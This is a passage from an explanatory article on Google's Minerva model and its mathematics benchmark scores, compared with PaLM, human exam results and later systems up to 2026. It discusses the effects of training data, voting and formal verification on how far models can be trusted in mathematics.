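Another 21 billion tokens came from arXiv, an online archive of scientific preprints. The researchers started with two million papers in LaTeX and kept 1.2 million after removing, for example, very long papers and those without section headings. During training, the web pages and the preprints each supplied 47.5% of the text. The remaining 5% was general text that PaLM had already been trained on.

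The table shows how the three sizes of PaLM and Minerva did on MATH.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The further training made the biggest difference for all three model sizes. It added 23 percentage points for the model with 62 billion parameters and 25 for the one with 540 billion. Even the smallest Minerva did better than the largest PaLM, which has over 60 times as many parameters.

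Model size mattered more after this training. The largest PaLM scored only about 7 points higher on MATH than the smallest, which fits the slow progress that Hendrycks and colleagues had seen. For Minerva, the difference was almost 20 points. Larger models could therefore make substantial progress on MATH without a new algorithm if they had suitable training data.

Minerva 540B scored only six points higher than Minerva 62B, but this probably understates the value of size, because the larger model had much less further training. Judging by the token counts, Minerva 62B was trained on the web pages about three times over, while Minerva 540B was trained on only about 70% of them, once.

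Voting across many attempts added 11 to 17 points. With voting, Minerva 62B scored almost ten points higher than Minerva 540B, a model almost nine times as large, did with a single solution.

On GSM8k, by contrast, a set of arithmetic word problems for middle-school pupils, the mathematical text added only two to four points, while voting added about 18 to 20. PaLM 540B scored 56.5% with one solution and 74.4% with voting, against 58.8% and 78.5% for Minerva 540B. The mathematical text probably added little because these problems are in everyday English with few formulas, so the largest PaLM could already handle many of them.

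Nobody can separate the causes this way for the Matura, because Lewkowycz and colleagues report no PaLM score on the exam and don't say whether they used voting. Most of the exam's tasks contain formulas, as MATH problems do, so training on mathematical text probably helped there too.

### What the exam added to the benchmarks

The benchmarks showed that Minerva was much better at mathematics than earlier language models. But it is hard to know what 50.3% on MATH means without trying some of the problems, and the only human scores for comparison came from six university students. For the Matura, results were available from about 270,000 people. The exam was also very recent, and CKE had written it to assess school-leavers, without considering what a language model could do.

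The difference is clear from OCWCourses, a benchmark that the researchers made from university course materials. It has 272 problems, over a third of them from a course on solid-state chemistry. Contractors rewrote the problems so that each made sense on its own and had a clearly marked answer that a program could check. Minerva 540B solved 17.6% with one solution and 30.8% with voting, against 7.1% for PaLM 540B with one solution. The result was evidence that the improvement extended beyond school mathematics, but there was no student average to compare it with. Other researchers could reuse the problems, however, and *Llemma* used them in 2023.

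Google's researchers also tested Minerva on GCSE mathematics, which about 700,000 pupils in the UK take each year at 16. Wu reported a score of 82% but gave no average for those pupils and no details of the test.

For measuring the model's ability, the exam was less useful than MATH. With 35 tasks, luck alone could easily move a score by eight percentage points. The same calculation for the 5,000 test problems in MATH gives

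$$\sqrt{\frac{0.503 \times 0.497}{5000}} \approx 0.7 \text{ percentage points.}$$

Other researchers can repeat the MATH test but not the Polish exam, because too many details of how the exam was run are missing. The basic level is also mostly routine work, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how well a model can do hard mathematics. MATH was a better test of that, and Minerva got half of its problems wrong.

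### Easy mistakes and unchecked reasoning

Researchers in mathematics and computing were impressed but had reservations. In Quanta Magazine's *To Teach Computers Math, Researchers Merge AI Approaches* (2023), Jason Rute of IBM Research calls the 65% a decent score for a real student and a particularly good one for a language model. Guy Gur-Ari, one of Minerva's creators, says in the same article that "scale helps surprisingly well with many tasks". On the MATH benchmark, the Minerva researchers' own results suggest that the choice of training data mattered at least as much as model size.

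One reason for doubt was that Minerva could solve a fairly difficult problem and fail on an easy one. *Minerva's mathematics test*, a short collection of its answers, has examples of both. Minerva correctly found that six people can sit at a round table in 48 ways if two of them must sit together. But when asked for the average of 71, 72, 73, 74 and 75, it got a sum of 375 instead of 365 and answered 75. A pupil would probably notice that the average of these numbers cannot be as large as the largest one.

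In another example, the model had to find the largest three-digit number whose digits multiply to 12. It correctly noted that the digits 2, 2 and 3 would work, then answered 932, whose digits multiply to 54. The right answer is 621.

These selected examples do not show how often Minerva made such mistakes, but they do suggest caution in interpreting an average score. A model and a pupil with the same total may have lost their points on very different questions. Candidates in Małopolska, for example, found the exam's question about means and medians easy. A teacher who knows what a pupil scoring 57% can do could easily misjudge a model with that score.

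Davis (2023) wrote in *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence* that no AI system at the time could reliably solve word problems that combine elementary mathematics with common sense. He thought this weakness might not matter for research in pure mathematics, but would matter wherever people apply mathematics to real situations. The Matura was only a limited test of this skill, because most of its tasks state the mathematics directly.

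A more basic objection was that Minerva could not check its own work. Siddhartha Gadgil, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, told Quanta Magazine that it sometimes gave "specious reasons for correct answers". The researchers' figures suggest that a reliable check would have improved its results considerably. When Minerva 62B wrote 256 solutions to each MATH problem, at least one had the right final answer for 84.5% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 43.4%. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimate that the first figure would still be above 68% if correct answers reached through faulty reasoning were excluded.

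For roughly a quarter of the problems, the model wrote a good solution but voting led to a different answer. A perfect checker could have improved Minerva 62B's score about as much as all its further training had. The model's own probabilities could not replace such a checker. When the researchers chose the solution to which the model assigned the highest probability, they got 23.8% right, compared with 42.0% for voting under the same marking rules.

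Christian Szegedy, another Google researcher, doubted that Minerva's approach would work for complicated problems. He and Wu were among the researchers who had instead proposed having a language model translate mathematics into a formal language that a computer can check. They tried this with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. Given two examples, Codex correctly translated just under 30% of nearly 4,000 competition problems. When it could not produce the right term in the formal language, it often made one up.

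Wu hoped that formal checking would also let researchers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the success or failure of its attempts. Programs had become extremely good at chess and Go this way, because the rules determine who has won. There was no equally dependable way to judge a mathematical solution written in ordinary language.

### GPT-4 and later results

Scores on MATH continued to rise quickly. By June 2023 the record was 69.6%, set by a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with further training on mathematics. This training used only 1.5 billion tokens, compared with 26 billion for Minerva 540B. Steinhardt thinks much of the improvement came from starting with a stronger model and training it on its own step-by-step solutions that reached the right answer.

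These scores exclude models that could use a calculator or run code. A reader of Steinhardt's review cited a score of 84.3% for GPT-4 when it could write and run programs. The common belief about tools was therefore partly right, because language models did better with tools, although they could get far without them.

Barnett (2021) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus, in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, how high the record would be by the start of 2025. It was 94.8%, higher than the 90% that a three-time olympiad gold medallist had scored under time pressure.

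When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the model's results on a range of exams. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (Culleton and Chang, 2026) summarises them, reporting that GPT-4 did well on two American tests, SAT Math and AP Calculus, and much better than its predecessor GPT-3.5, but was still far below expert level on competition problems. Minerva had shown the same pattern nine months earlier, with a respectable score on a routine exam and much weaker results on competition problems.

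Tasks with diagrams remained difficult for longer, which matters because Minerva skipped the Matura tasks that relied on graphs. Culleton and Chang had ChatGPT-5 write 25 problems about forces on objects at rest, and it solved all of them as text. It solved 17 when they turned the problems into diagrams, and 15 when they changed the numbers in the diagrams. The sample is small and the problems are from engineering, but the results suggest that leaving out the graph tasks could have affected a model's score more than a pupil's.

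Researchers have also used the Matura again. Jassem and colleagues published a collection of closed tasks in 2025 that includes the date of each exam, so others can limit a test to exams newer than a model's training data. An experienced examiner trained by CKE helped with *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), a benchmark based on the history Matura. Lewkowycz and colleagues mention no such help with the mathematics exam.

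By 2026, models were beating the best candidates on much harder exams. Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026) reports that the company LifePrompt gave three models that year's entrance exams for Japan's two most prestigious universities. On the University of Tokyo's science exam, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550, with full marks in mathematics, while the best human applicant scored 453. Two years earlier, GPT-4 had failed to reach the same university's pass mark.

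Progress on olympiad problems was just as fast. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes this as when mathematicians who had dismissed such models as too unreliable began to try them. In July 2026 *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, from the news agency AFP, reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced full marks for their systems on that year's problems.

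These results answer Szegedy's doubt about complicated problems, but the later systems differed from Minerva in training as well as size. From 2024, AI companies trained models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, much as Wu had hoped, though often without translating the solutions into a formal language.

Formal checking became important too. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified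 it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
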